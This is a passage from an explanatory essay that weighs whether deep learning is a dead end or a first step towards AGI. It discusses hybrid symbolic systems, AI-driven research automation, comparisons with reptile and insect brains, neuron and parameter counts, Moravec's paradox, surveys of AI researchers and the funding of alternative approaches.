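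The language models solved the 2025 Olympiad's geometry problem without a special engine, which fits Sutton's pattern. HAGeo is a counterexample, since its handwritten rules beat the original AlphaGeometry and need only ordinary processors. But Sutton accepts that handwritten rules can help in the short term, and HAGeo works on one narrow subject whose rules do not change.

Hassabis takes a position between the two. He told Kantrowitz that hybrids such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are among DeepMind's most important work. But when asked whether a model with a lot of hard-coded material could be AGI, he said no, then added that it depends on what "a lot" means. He considers the ability to learn in any domain almost a defining feature of AGI.

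Marcus is right that many of the most capable systems are hybrids, but they do not much resemble his equal mixture with Cyc. In most of them, a network handles the larger part of the task and uses the symbolic part as a general tool. Language models do not clearly support Sutton's view either, because they learn mostly from what people have written.

New companies are testing closer combinations of language models and symbolic methods. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to start Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that has small holes however finely people weave it. He thinks that truly new ideas require a symbolic procedure that can revise its own concepts. His company says that its system, when asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, proposed a layered lattice like the scales of a butterfly's wing.

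As a simple ablation, journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model. It produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. The example therefore gives no reason to think the symbolic part was necessary.

### Using AI to do AI research

If deep learning lacks a component needed for artificial general intelligence, language models may help people find it. They already help to improve the methods used to build them. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one operation used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This saves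 the company money but is far from a new method of learning.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, saying it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

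In the same month, Anthropic said its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. The company did not find a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These figures conflict less than they appear to. Suppose the 26% is a share of research time, and Claude could do that share instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require removing half of the time. Claude can also speed up work it does not lead, which may help explain why METR estimated in a later study that progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

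Well-specified tasks are the easier part of research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw a similar outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and authors may judge an approach harshly if it differs from their own. Still, the study suggests that agents need more than the ability to run every experiment to produce research that experts accept.

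Finding a successor to the current paradigm would be harder still. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that language models will struggle to "go outside" the paradigm that produced them. This seems plausible because the models learn from papers about existing methods, and because new methods are hard to test. A program can check in seconds whether a calculation runs faster, but a new way of learning may, like neural networks before 2012, look worse than the old one until somebody has spent months and a great deal of computing on it.

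Hassabis proposes a similar test. In 2016, AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hassabis told Y Combinator that he wants a system that can invent Go itself when asked only for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master. He thinks today's systems clearly can't do this. But he says they may not be missing anything, and that a sufficiently creative person might get such results by using them differently.

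The history of the transformer somewhat supports the more hopeful view. Its inventors took attention from a translation system published in 2014, and the connections that let information skip layers from an image network published in 2015. Their main change was to remove the recurrent network that earlier translation systems had used. If the next paradigm is also a new arrangement of published ideas, a model that can combine ideas and run thousands of experiments might find it without inventing anything as original as the game of Go.

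Deep learning is already a research tool in the weaker sense, since researchers at the leading companies use language models to write code and run experiments. No model is publicly known to have found a new paradigm, so the stronger claim is still a forecast. Developers could test it on a small scale by training a model only on text from before 2017 and asking it to improve on the translation systems of that time. If the model arrived at something like the transformer, Marblestone's doubt would be much harder to maintain.

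## The comparison with modelling a small part of a reptile brain

A system can be very far from general intelligence and still be a step towards it. Suppose that scientists built a model of one small part of a lizard's brain, such as the part that turns its head towards a moving insect. The model couldn't talk, plan a journey or do arithmetic, but it would be odd to call it a dead end. Its makers would have learned how a group of real neurons produces useful behaviour, and they could try the same methods on a larger part, then on a whole lizard brain, a mouse's and perhaps one day a person's. Deep learning may be similar, and its faults may only show that it is at an early stage.

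This is a good reply to anyone who calls a method a dead end just because today's systems lack much of what people can do. To show that deep learning is a building block, however, the comparison needs four premises:

1. Artificial neural networks model brain tissue.
2. A reptile's brain is an earlier stage of the human brain.
3. Present AI systems are small compared with a human brain.
4. Modelling the part helps people to build the whole.

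Some biologists' accounts of evolution make the comparison more attractive. *Five Breakthroughs* (2021) describes the human brain as the result of a series of changes, each depending on earlier ones. These changes produced, in order, the abilities to steer towards food, learn from reward, imagine events, understand other minds and speak. If intelligence can develop only in an order like this, anyone who wants to build a human mind has to start with something much simpler.

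### What networks took from brains

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as devices that are either on or off, and showed that a network of them could do simple logic. In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger with use. Rosenblatt's perceptron drew on both ideas. But the science historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), calls the 1943 account "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems.

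Convolutional networks are based more directly on the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to a bar of light at a particular angle in a particular place. Others responded to a bar at that angle anywhere within a small area, as if they were combining signals from several neurons of the first kind. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with two types of unit modelled on these cells, and later convolutional networks use a similar arrangement.

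For example, suppose four units detect vertical edges in four neighbouring places, and their outputs are 0, 0.9, 0 and 0. A unit in the next layer outputs the largest of these values, 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the right, the four outputs become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, but the unit in the next layer still outputs 0.9. The network can therefore recognise the edge in either position.

Trained networks can also resemble the brain in ways that nobody designed. In 2014, researchers at MIT trained a network to recognise objects, then compared it with recordings from a part of the monkey brain that does the same job. The network's last layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses, although the researchers had not trained the network on those recordings. Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT has since found similarities in how language models and human brains process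 sentences.

But a real neuron is far more complicated than a unit in a network. It sends other neurons chemicals that make them more or less likely to fire, and the timing and rate of its signals can also carry information. Cobb describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, which fires more the further the maggot's body stretches. According to Quanta Magazine, a deep network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Brains also use slower-acting chemicals, called neuromodulators, to change how whole regions behave over seconds or minutes.

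Language models are even less like brain tissue. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and researchers developed the transformer to improve translation. Nobody built GPT-6 Astra to reproduce measurements of a brain, and people judge it by its answers. The first premise is therefore false if it means that deep networks are models of brain tissue. A few designs did take useful ideas from brain tissue, but from the cortex of cats rather than the brains of reptiles.

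### The triune brain

The popular idea that people have a reptile's brain inside their own comes mainly from Paul MacLean, an American neuroscientist who developed the theory of the "triune brain" in the 1960s. *Art therapy and neuroscience* summarises its three layers:

| Layer | Main structures | Supposed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reptilian | Basal ganglia and parts of the midbrain and diencephalon | Instinct and routine |
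| Early mammalian | Limbic system | Parental care, vocal communication and play |
| Late mammalian | Neocortex and thalamus | Perception, thought and language |

MacLean compared these layers to "three interconnected biological computers". *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) quotes the passage, then calls the model outdated and inaccurate. *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* is more sympathetic, describing the three brains as cooperating and as more than stacked layers. *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, holds the astronomer Carl Sagan partly responsible for spreading the idea. His 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden* won a Pulitzer Prize.

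Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) explain in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* that specialists in the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject MacLean's idea that new brain structures formed on top of old ones. They were writing for psychologists, because introductory psychology textbooks still teach the idea. If MacLean were right, an engineer might build the reptile layer first and then add the other two.

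Part of the mistake is about ancestry. The ancestors of mammals split from those of lizards, crocodiles and birds about 320 million years ago. Modern lizards are therefore our distant cousins, and their brains have been evolving for as long as ours. The supposedly reptilian parts are also older than reptiles. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia. *Lampreys and spinal cord regeneration* notes that lampreys, which have no jaws, also have the basic plan of the vertebrate brain.

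Reptiles also have versions of the brain parts that MacLean thought mammals had added. *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* describes a study of the pallium in turtles and lizards. In mammals, this region includes the cortex. The reptiles' inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, match types in the mouse cortex and often express the same marker genes.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, compared gene activity in brain cells from people, mice, bearded dragons and lampreys. They grouped each species' cells and used a program to match the groups across species. About 76% of the matches between neuron groups were within the same broad family, as were 91% of those between groups of other brain cells. Most of these families did not match well with the neurons of amphioxus, a small fish-like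 animal without a true vertebrate brain. Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the families appeared early in vertebrate evolution, long before reptiles.

The "old" parts of the brain also kept changing. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* (2023) reports clusters of neurons in the human brainstem that other species do not appear to have. The turtle and lizard study found that many excitatory neurons in the mammalian cortex belong to new types, so the human brain isn't just an enlarged lizard brain either.

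The second premise is therefore wrong as stated, but another version of the comparison still works. If evolution mostly enlarged and modified parts that small brains already had, then a complete model of a small brain could be a good start towards a model of a large one. But a model of only one part would lack the rest of the brain's overall plan, and similarities among animals are not evidence that a transformer shares that plan.

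### Neuron counts and model sizes

To count neurons, researchers can dissolve a brain into a liquid, stain the cell nuclei and count those in a small sample. If 10 millilitres of liquid contain 7.8 million neuron nuclei per millilitre, the brain had 78 million neurons. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) used this method on 107 species of reptile and combined the results with data on birds and mammals.

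| Animal | Body weight | Neurons in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Goldcrest, a small bird | 4.5 g | 164 million |
| Golden hamster | 168 g | 84 million |
| Asian water monitor, a lizard | 3.9 kg | 78 million |
| Nile crocodile | 90 kg | 83 million |
| Human | About 70 kg | 86 billion |

A person thus has about 1,000 times as many neurons as a crocodile of roughly similar weight. Birds and mammals typically have about 20 times as many as a reptile of their size. Kverková and colleagues found only four major increases in the number of neurons for a given body size in over 300 million years. These occurred in birds, mammals, a large group of land birds, and primates. None occurred in reptiles, so small brains don't inevitably evolve into large ones.

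More neurons do not always mean more intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all are in its cerebellum, which helps to control movement. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) reports that body size explains 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals. A larger animal may therefore have more neurons without being able to solve harder problems.

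In the 2022 exchange with Marcus, Scott Alexander compared the sizes of networks and brains. He counted about 1 billion parameters for GPT-2 and 100 billion for GPT-3. For the human brain he gave 100 trillion, roughly its number of synapses, and called this the "irresponsible answer" because parameters and synapses are not equivalent. On these figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a human brain and GPT-3 1,000 times smaller. Alexander argued that failures at these sizes couldn't show that a brain-sized network would fail.

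He did not include a reptile, but one can be added using the human ratio of about 1,160 synapses per neuron. If a water monitor has the same ratio, which is only an assumption, its brain has about 90 billion synapses. The table also includes Kimi K2, a Chinese language model from 2025, and LeCun's estimate for a cat, which multiplies 800 million neurons by 2,000 synapses per neuron.

| Network or brain | Parameters or synapses | Fraction of the human figure |
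|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1 billion | 1/100,000 |
| Water monitor | 90 billion | About 1/1,100 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 100 billion | 1/1,000 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 1/100 |
| Cat, by LeCun's estimate | 1.6 trillion | About 1/60 |
| Human | 100 trillion | 1 |

By this count, GPT-2 was the size of a small part of a reptile's brain, but GPT-3 was as large as the whole brain. A comparison with today's largest models would need an animal with a larger brain.

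The table depends on the assumption that a parameter is worth one synapse, which may be wrong in either direction. A synapse can change in ways that a single number doesn't capture, so it may be worth several parameters. But a convolutional network can apply the same nine weights at every point of a picture, while a brain would need about 450,000 separate connections to do this for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Computers also use their weights much faster than neurons can fire.

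GPT-3 would be about one-ninth the size of a water monitor's brain if a synapse were equivalent to ten parameters, but the size of 110 such brains if one parameter were equivalent to 100 synapses. Nobody knows the right ratio, and there may not be a single one.

Jon Krohn, a neuroscientist who hosts the SuperDataScience podcast, thinks size is the wrong thing to compare, because even bird and reptile brains have many kinds of specialised parts, whereas a language model repeats the same transformer design many times. He also says that computers cannot match the brain's parallel processing and might need something like quantum computing to do so. This second point is weak, because the chips that run language models already do thousands of calculations at once. The lack of variety is a better objection, though training can make layers with the same design do different jobs.

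Alexander expects less need for specialised parts. Only about 5 million years separate people from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, which he thinks was enough time for the brain to grow but not for a fundamentally new design to evolve. He also cites the brain's plasticity, its ability to use one area for another's work. In one experiment, researchers redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and its neurons learned to respond to visual patterns.

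These facts suggest that a flexible learning system can gain a lot from being larger. But chimpanzees already had the design that worked in people, whereas nobody knows whether transformers have an adequate design. Alexander gave his account close to a 50% chance of being right.

### Working models of a worm and a fly

Scientists have built models of very small nervous systems, which are examples of such a first step. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram in 1986, and since 2011 volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been trying to simulate the whole animal.

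The wiring diagram was not enough, because it shows which neurons connect but gives little information about how strongly they affect one another. In 2023, researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of the others. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch.

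In 2024, a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence simulated 136 of the worm's neurons along with its muscles and the fluid around it. The researchers adjusted the connections until the activity of the simulated neurons resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm moved towards food in a zigzag, much as real worms do. But a living worm also lays eggs, reacts to touch and can learn to avoid bacteria that have made it ill, and no published model does everything the animal can.

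The fruit fly is much more complicated. A map of an adult female's brain, published in October 2024, shows 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A water monitor has roughly 560 times as many neurons, so a model of a fly's brain is about the size of a model of a small part of a reptile's.

Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere used the map to simulate most of the fly's brain, giving every neuron the same simple properties. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the signals spread to a neuron that makes the fly extend its mouthparts. They then tested many of the model's predictions on living flies, and most were right. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that could walk, groom and feed. However, the company's engineers chose which neurons would control the body, and separate programs calculated the leg movements.

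Deep learning helped with another fly model, also from 2024. Researchers built it from the known wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They did not know the properties of each neuron or the strength of each connection, so they used gradient steps to find values that let the network detect motion in videos. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which they had not used in training. Deep learning also traced most of the neurons in the images used to make the fly map, and people corrected the mistakes.

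These models are first steps towards simulating larger brains. Automatic tracing let researchers go from mapping hundreds of neurons to mapping more than 100,000, and they have since used similar methods on a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and measuring how they all behave would be even harder than mapping them.

The models that most resemble a small part of a brain can find food or detect motion, while language models, which resemble brains much less, can write programs and prove theorems. Copying animal brains in order of size is one possible route to AGI, but developers did not need to complete any of it to build models with abilities that, among animals, only humans have.

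### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that a small success guarantees that the same method will lead to the larger goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later used it for the assumption that every improvement in a program, however trivial, moves the field along a continuous path to AI. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, notes that people have described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as steps along such a path. She also repeats a remark by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

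The tallest known tree is about 116 metres high, so a monkey at the top would be about one 3.3-millionth of the way to the Moon. But climbing a tree isn't a false start because the distance covered is so small. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, less than many monkeys climb, and liquid-fuelled rockets carried people to the Moon 43 years later.

The difference is that a small rocket and a Moon rocket work in the same way. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the main equation in 1903:

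Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

- Δv is the change in speed that the rocket can achieve.
- u is the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine.
- m₀ is the rocket's mass with its fuel, and m₁ is its mass afterwards.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of roughly 9 kilometres a second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, m₀/m₁ must be e³, or about 20. A rocket that weighs 20 tonnes at launch would therefore have one tonne left in orbit, including its empty tanks and engines. This is difficult, but engineers can make it easier by building the rocket in several stages and dropping each when its fuel runs out.

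The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that nobody 200 years ago could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. He adds that they might not have been powerful enough if the Earth were twice as wide. At the same density, such a planet would have twice the gravity, and reaching orbit would take about twice the speed. The mass ratio would rise to e⁶, or about 400. Goddard's rocket could still have risen a few metres there, but it would have been a much less promising step towards spaceflight.

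No one has an equation for general intelligence like Tsiolkovsky's for rockets. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not the loss at which a model could do everything a person can. Without such an equation, the best evidence that an approach is a first step towards general intelligence is that the main obstacle shrinks as work continues and that later systems reuse what earlier ones achieved.

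Deep Blue does badly on both counts. Its chess chips and hand-tuned rules were of little use for understanding language or recognising objects. AlphaGo does better. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the fallacy is real but points out that DeepMind quickly went from AlphaGo to MuZero, which learned board games and Atari games without being given the rules. AlphaProof later combined a network with tree search in a similar way for mathematics.

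One of Bar-Hillel's own examples shows an obstacle shrinking. In 1960, he argued that no imaginable computer program could correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toys. People know that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel was right about the translation programs of his day, which had no such knowledge. Language models, which descend from networks built for translation, now usually get sentences like this right.

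Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense. This obstacle has also shrunk. When Alexander put Marcus's questions about everyday situations to a five-year-old, she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and GPT-4 later did much better. But Mitchell warns that networks often learn shortcuts that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a network that has only seen cows in fields may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. When that happens, a higher test score exaggerates how much the obstacle has shrunk.

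There has been less progress on other obstacles, and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing new long-term memories. Deep learning therefore looks like a true first step towards some parts of general intelligence, including language and mathematics, but the case that it will lead to lasting memory is still weak. Developers also reuse pretrained networks in robots and proof systems. None of this evidence depends on whether deep learning resembles a reptile's brain.

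### Why AI has not followed evolution's order

In 1999, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would pass through roughly the same stages as animals. He expected computing power to determine how quickly they did so.

| Year | Comparable animal | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Simple chores, such as dusting and taking out the rubbish |
| 2020 | Mouse | Learn from success and failure |
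| 2030 | Monkey | Try out actions in a simulation of the world |
| 2040 | Human | Reason about abstract ideas |

Moravec estimated that a human-level robot would need about 100 trillion instructions a second. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can do nearly ten times that many simple arithmetic operations a second. The two measures are not quite the same, but the computing power clearly arrived earlier than Moravec expected. The abilities have come in a different order from his, since AI systems can reason about advanced mathematics, which is in the last stage on his list, while robots still struggle with many chores from the first stage.

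Moravec had explained why this might happen. Mitchell quotes his observation, now called Moravec's paradox, that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought that perception and movement had improved through about a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning was only the "thinnest veneer" on top. He expected engineers to combine existing reasoning programs with robots that had already mastered the physical world, so human-level reasoning still came last in his forecast.

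Mitchell states the paradox more broadly, saying that the things people do without much thought are the hardest for machines. Her examples included holding a conversation, which language models now do well. Moravec's version fits that success better, because speech is easy for people but evolved very recently. Still, evolutionary age may not be the main reason some tasks are harder for machines, because developers also have far more training data for language and mathematics than for physical chores, and can check the results more easily.

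LeCun made a similar point about cats in 2024. By his rough count, the largest language models had about as many parameters as a cat has synapses, but a cat remembers, understands the physical world and plans its movements much better. He has often said that AI should reach cat-level intelligence before anyone worries about human-level intelligence. But language models can write programs and cats can't, so whether a model ranks above or below a cat depends on which abilities are compared.

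Language models could skip stages because they learn from the writing of people whose brains had already gone through them. A lizard had no such source, and had to inherit or learn everything it needed to survive. Because language models can skip stages, their success at mathematics does not prove that they have acquired the older skills. If LeCun is right about planning, developers will have to build some of these skills separately. Early results from robots that use pretrained language models suggest that developers could also get part of the way to these skills by starting with language, the reverse of evolution's order.

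## What researchers believe and how long a change of method would take

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This question was much narrower than whether the technology is a dead end, though several journalists presented the result as a verdict that it is. The answers also don't show that AGI is far away, because that depends on how long it takes to find whatever is missing.

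### The AAAI survey

The survey was part of a study of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people responded, about 20% of them students. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in producing AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The panel took this to suggest doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms are sufficient". But someone who thought AGI needed only a better memory could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to replace neural networks altogether. Respondents may also have understood "current AI approaches" differently. Some may have included the reasoning models that OpenAI had begun to release a few months earlier, while others may have thought only of larger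 pretraining runs.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, his chapter of the same study, Brooks gives a response rate of 36% and warns about self-selection. If the AGI questions drew a similar response, about 150 to 260 people answered them. A random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the doubters would still be a clear majority. However, the margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that people who chose to answer had different opinions from those who didn't.

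The respondents also had much weaker models to judge by. In March 2025, no AI system had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and leading models scored under 5% on the second version of ARC. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that some respondents pointed to OpenAI's failure to produce GPT-5, which the company later released that August. In Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, panel member Henry Kautz said that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, because their perception lags a year or two behind the technology.

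Later progress doesn't prove the 76% wrong, since much of it came from reinforcement learning and from giving models more time to reason. But anyone who doubted because models were weak at mathematics has good reason to reconsider.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to organise the study, had a more basic objection. He told Live Science that current methods all train large "feedforward circuits", in which signals pass through once from input to output. In his view, such a circuit has to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and will still have gaps. As an example, he said that ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. Reasoning steps weaken this objection because they let a model make more than one pass, but they do not guarantee that the gaps will disappear.

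### How "unlikely" became "dead end"

In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, Landymore writes that it is "safe to say" that researchers widely see scaling as a dead end, but this is his own inference from the 76%. Live Science also uses "dead end" in its headline, and replaces "current AI approaches" with large language models. Gizmodo changes "unlikely" to the stronger claim that scaling "will not be sufficient".

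Other articles changed the question more. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, writes that 76% of researchers dismiss AGI as an "unrealistic goal" with existing technology. The headline leaves out the mention of existing technology, which turns doubt about one method into doubt about AGI itself. Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, published by IBM, says most respondents believe deep learning alone isn't enough. That may be true of many of them, but the question was about scaling.

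The study is more positive than these headlines. Its chapter on embodied AI says researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, and it identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. It is hard to know what they meant by 50%, because a system like AlphaProof might count as mostly neural by computing time but mostly symbolic by lines of code.

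### Other surveys

The news site Cybernews asked the most similar later question in an online survey of 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said that they might be.

The difference between 76% and 52% doesn't show that doubt fell, because the two surveys reached different people and asked different questions. Someone can think that scaling is insufficient without thinking that the missing part is a fundamental breakthrough. The survey of 103 people also has a margin of error of about 10 points, even if its sample was random. Some of its answers are inconsistent, since 23 people (22.3%) said that AGI already exists but only 20 said that current methods are sufficient. At least three people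 therefore thought AGI had arrived without being sure that current methods could produce it.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, used a much larger sample. It invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that only about 10% of those invited replied and that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

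This survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not about scaling. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, while the AAAI panel was at work, so doubt about scaling was widespread at the same time as researchers were forecasting human-level AI within 20 years. But those forecasts depend heavily on wording. The researchers' date for when machines could automate every occupation was 2098.

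Researchers' opinions about methods can also go out of date quickly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents could choose one or more approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, and 39.6% chose artificial neural networks. Almost a third chose methods "completely unknown" at the time. Most respondents did not foresee how important neural networks would become, although the ImageNet result came out around then.

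### Whether language models crowd out other methods

If most of the field works on one method, the missing ideas may take longer to find. This is the basis of François Chollet's claim that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The remark circulated again in October 2026, but Voss (2026) points out in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that he made it in 2024. Chollet's reasons, given in an interview with Patel that year, were that OpenAI's secrecy had led other leading companies to stop publishing their best research and that the excitement about language models had drawn attention away from everything else.

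The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Companies do publish less, but in one case secrecy delayed other researchers by only a few months. OpenAI released o1 without explaining its method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described how to train a reasoning model in January 2025.

The second reason depends on how much the whole field has grown. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI and half of them study something other than language models. If the field grows to 10,000 and that share falls to 10%, the number working on alternatives still doubles, from 500 to 1,000, although they may find it harder to get jobs and computing time. To justify a figure of five to ten years, Chollet would have to show what researchers would have discovered without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe.

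There is better evidence that research has become less varied. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped growing in recent years, and that companies' research was less diverse than universities' but more influential. Johan Chu and James Evans's 2021 study of 1.8 billion citations suggests that this happens in many subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers, citations increasingly go to those that are already famous, and it becomes harder for new work to become central.

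Both studies came out before ChatGPT, so they show that the narrowing had already begun, but not how much OpenAI added to it. More recent evidence is mostly opinion. In Brooks's chapter, 74% of those who answered said hype drives the directions of AI research. David Danks, a philosopher who studies machine learning, told the Computing Community Consortium that the field had moved from ingenuity towards computing on massive data sets. He thought methods naturally come in and out of fashion, but that a chart he had shown understated how dominant neural networks had become.

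### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. By Hooker's account, other researchers did the same task a year later with only two such cores and four graphics chips, which were originally developed for video games.

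The transformer also suits these chips. A recurrent network has to read a training text of 1,000 tokens in order, which takes 1,000 consecutive steps. A transformer can process all 1,000 positions in each layer at the same time, which keeps thousands of small processors busy.

This makes it hard to compare new methods fairly. Suppose a new method needs a third as much arithmetic as a transformer to learn the same thing, but existing chips do that arithmetic ten times more slowly. Training would take about 3.3 times as long, and a company might reasonably reject the method even though it learns more efficiently. Chip makers would have little reason to design hardware for it until somebody had shown that it worked on a large scale.

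### Money for alternatives

Chollet's account fits 2024 better than 2026. LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence each raised over $1 billion in 2026 with no product to sell, from investors paying for the possibility that language models will not be enough. The News International lists Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment company, among the leaders of AMI's round.

Two billion dollars is small compared with the $80 billion that, according to Landymore, Microsoft committed to AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. But much of that infrastructure serves customers, and finding a new idea can be cheap. Google's researchers, for example, trained the larger of their two original transformers in three and a half days on eight chips. Showing that an idea works at the largest scale costs far more. Either company's funding might pay for only about one training run of the size leading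 developers were expected to reach by 2027.

This funding is good evidence that money is still available for ideas other than language models. But both companies still rely on deep learning, so it is weak evidence of whether someone with an alternative to neural networks could raise as much.

### Who gains from each view

Companies that sell language models benefit when investors expect AGI soon. Fortune (2025) notes that their leaders' predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes himself as "70 to 80% there" in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Russell told Live Science that the companies have invested too much to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down".

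Critics have interests too. Marcus writes books about the faults of current AI and sold his AI company to Uber. LeCun's investors would have less reason to fund him if language models reached AGI first. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, works for IBM and favours combining neural networks with explicit rules, an approach IBM is developing. University researchers cannot afford the largest training runs, so they have some reason to hope that progress doesn't depend on scale alone.

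These interests are a reason to check people's claims, but they do not show who is right. LeCun criticised language models while Meta, then his employer, was spending billions on them, and he may have founded his company because of what he already believed. Statements that go against a speaker's interests deserve more weight. Hassabis sells language models but thinks there is an even chance that AGI needs another big idea, and LeCun accepts that the models he wants to replace will become more useful.

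### Alexander's estimate of the wait

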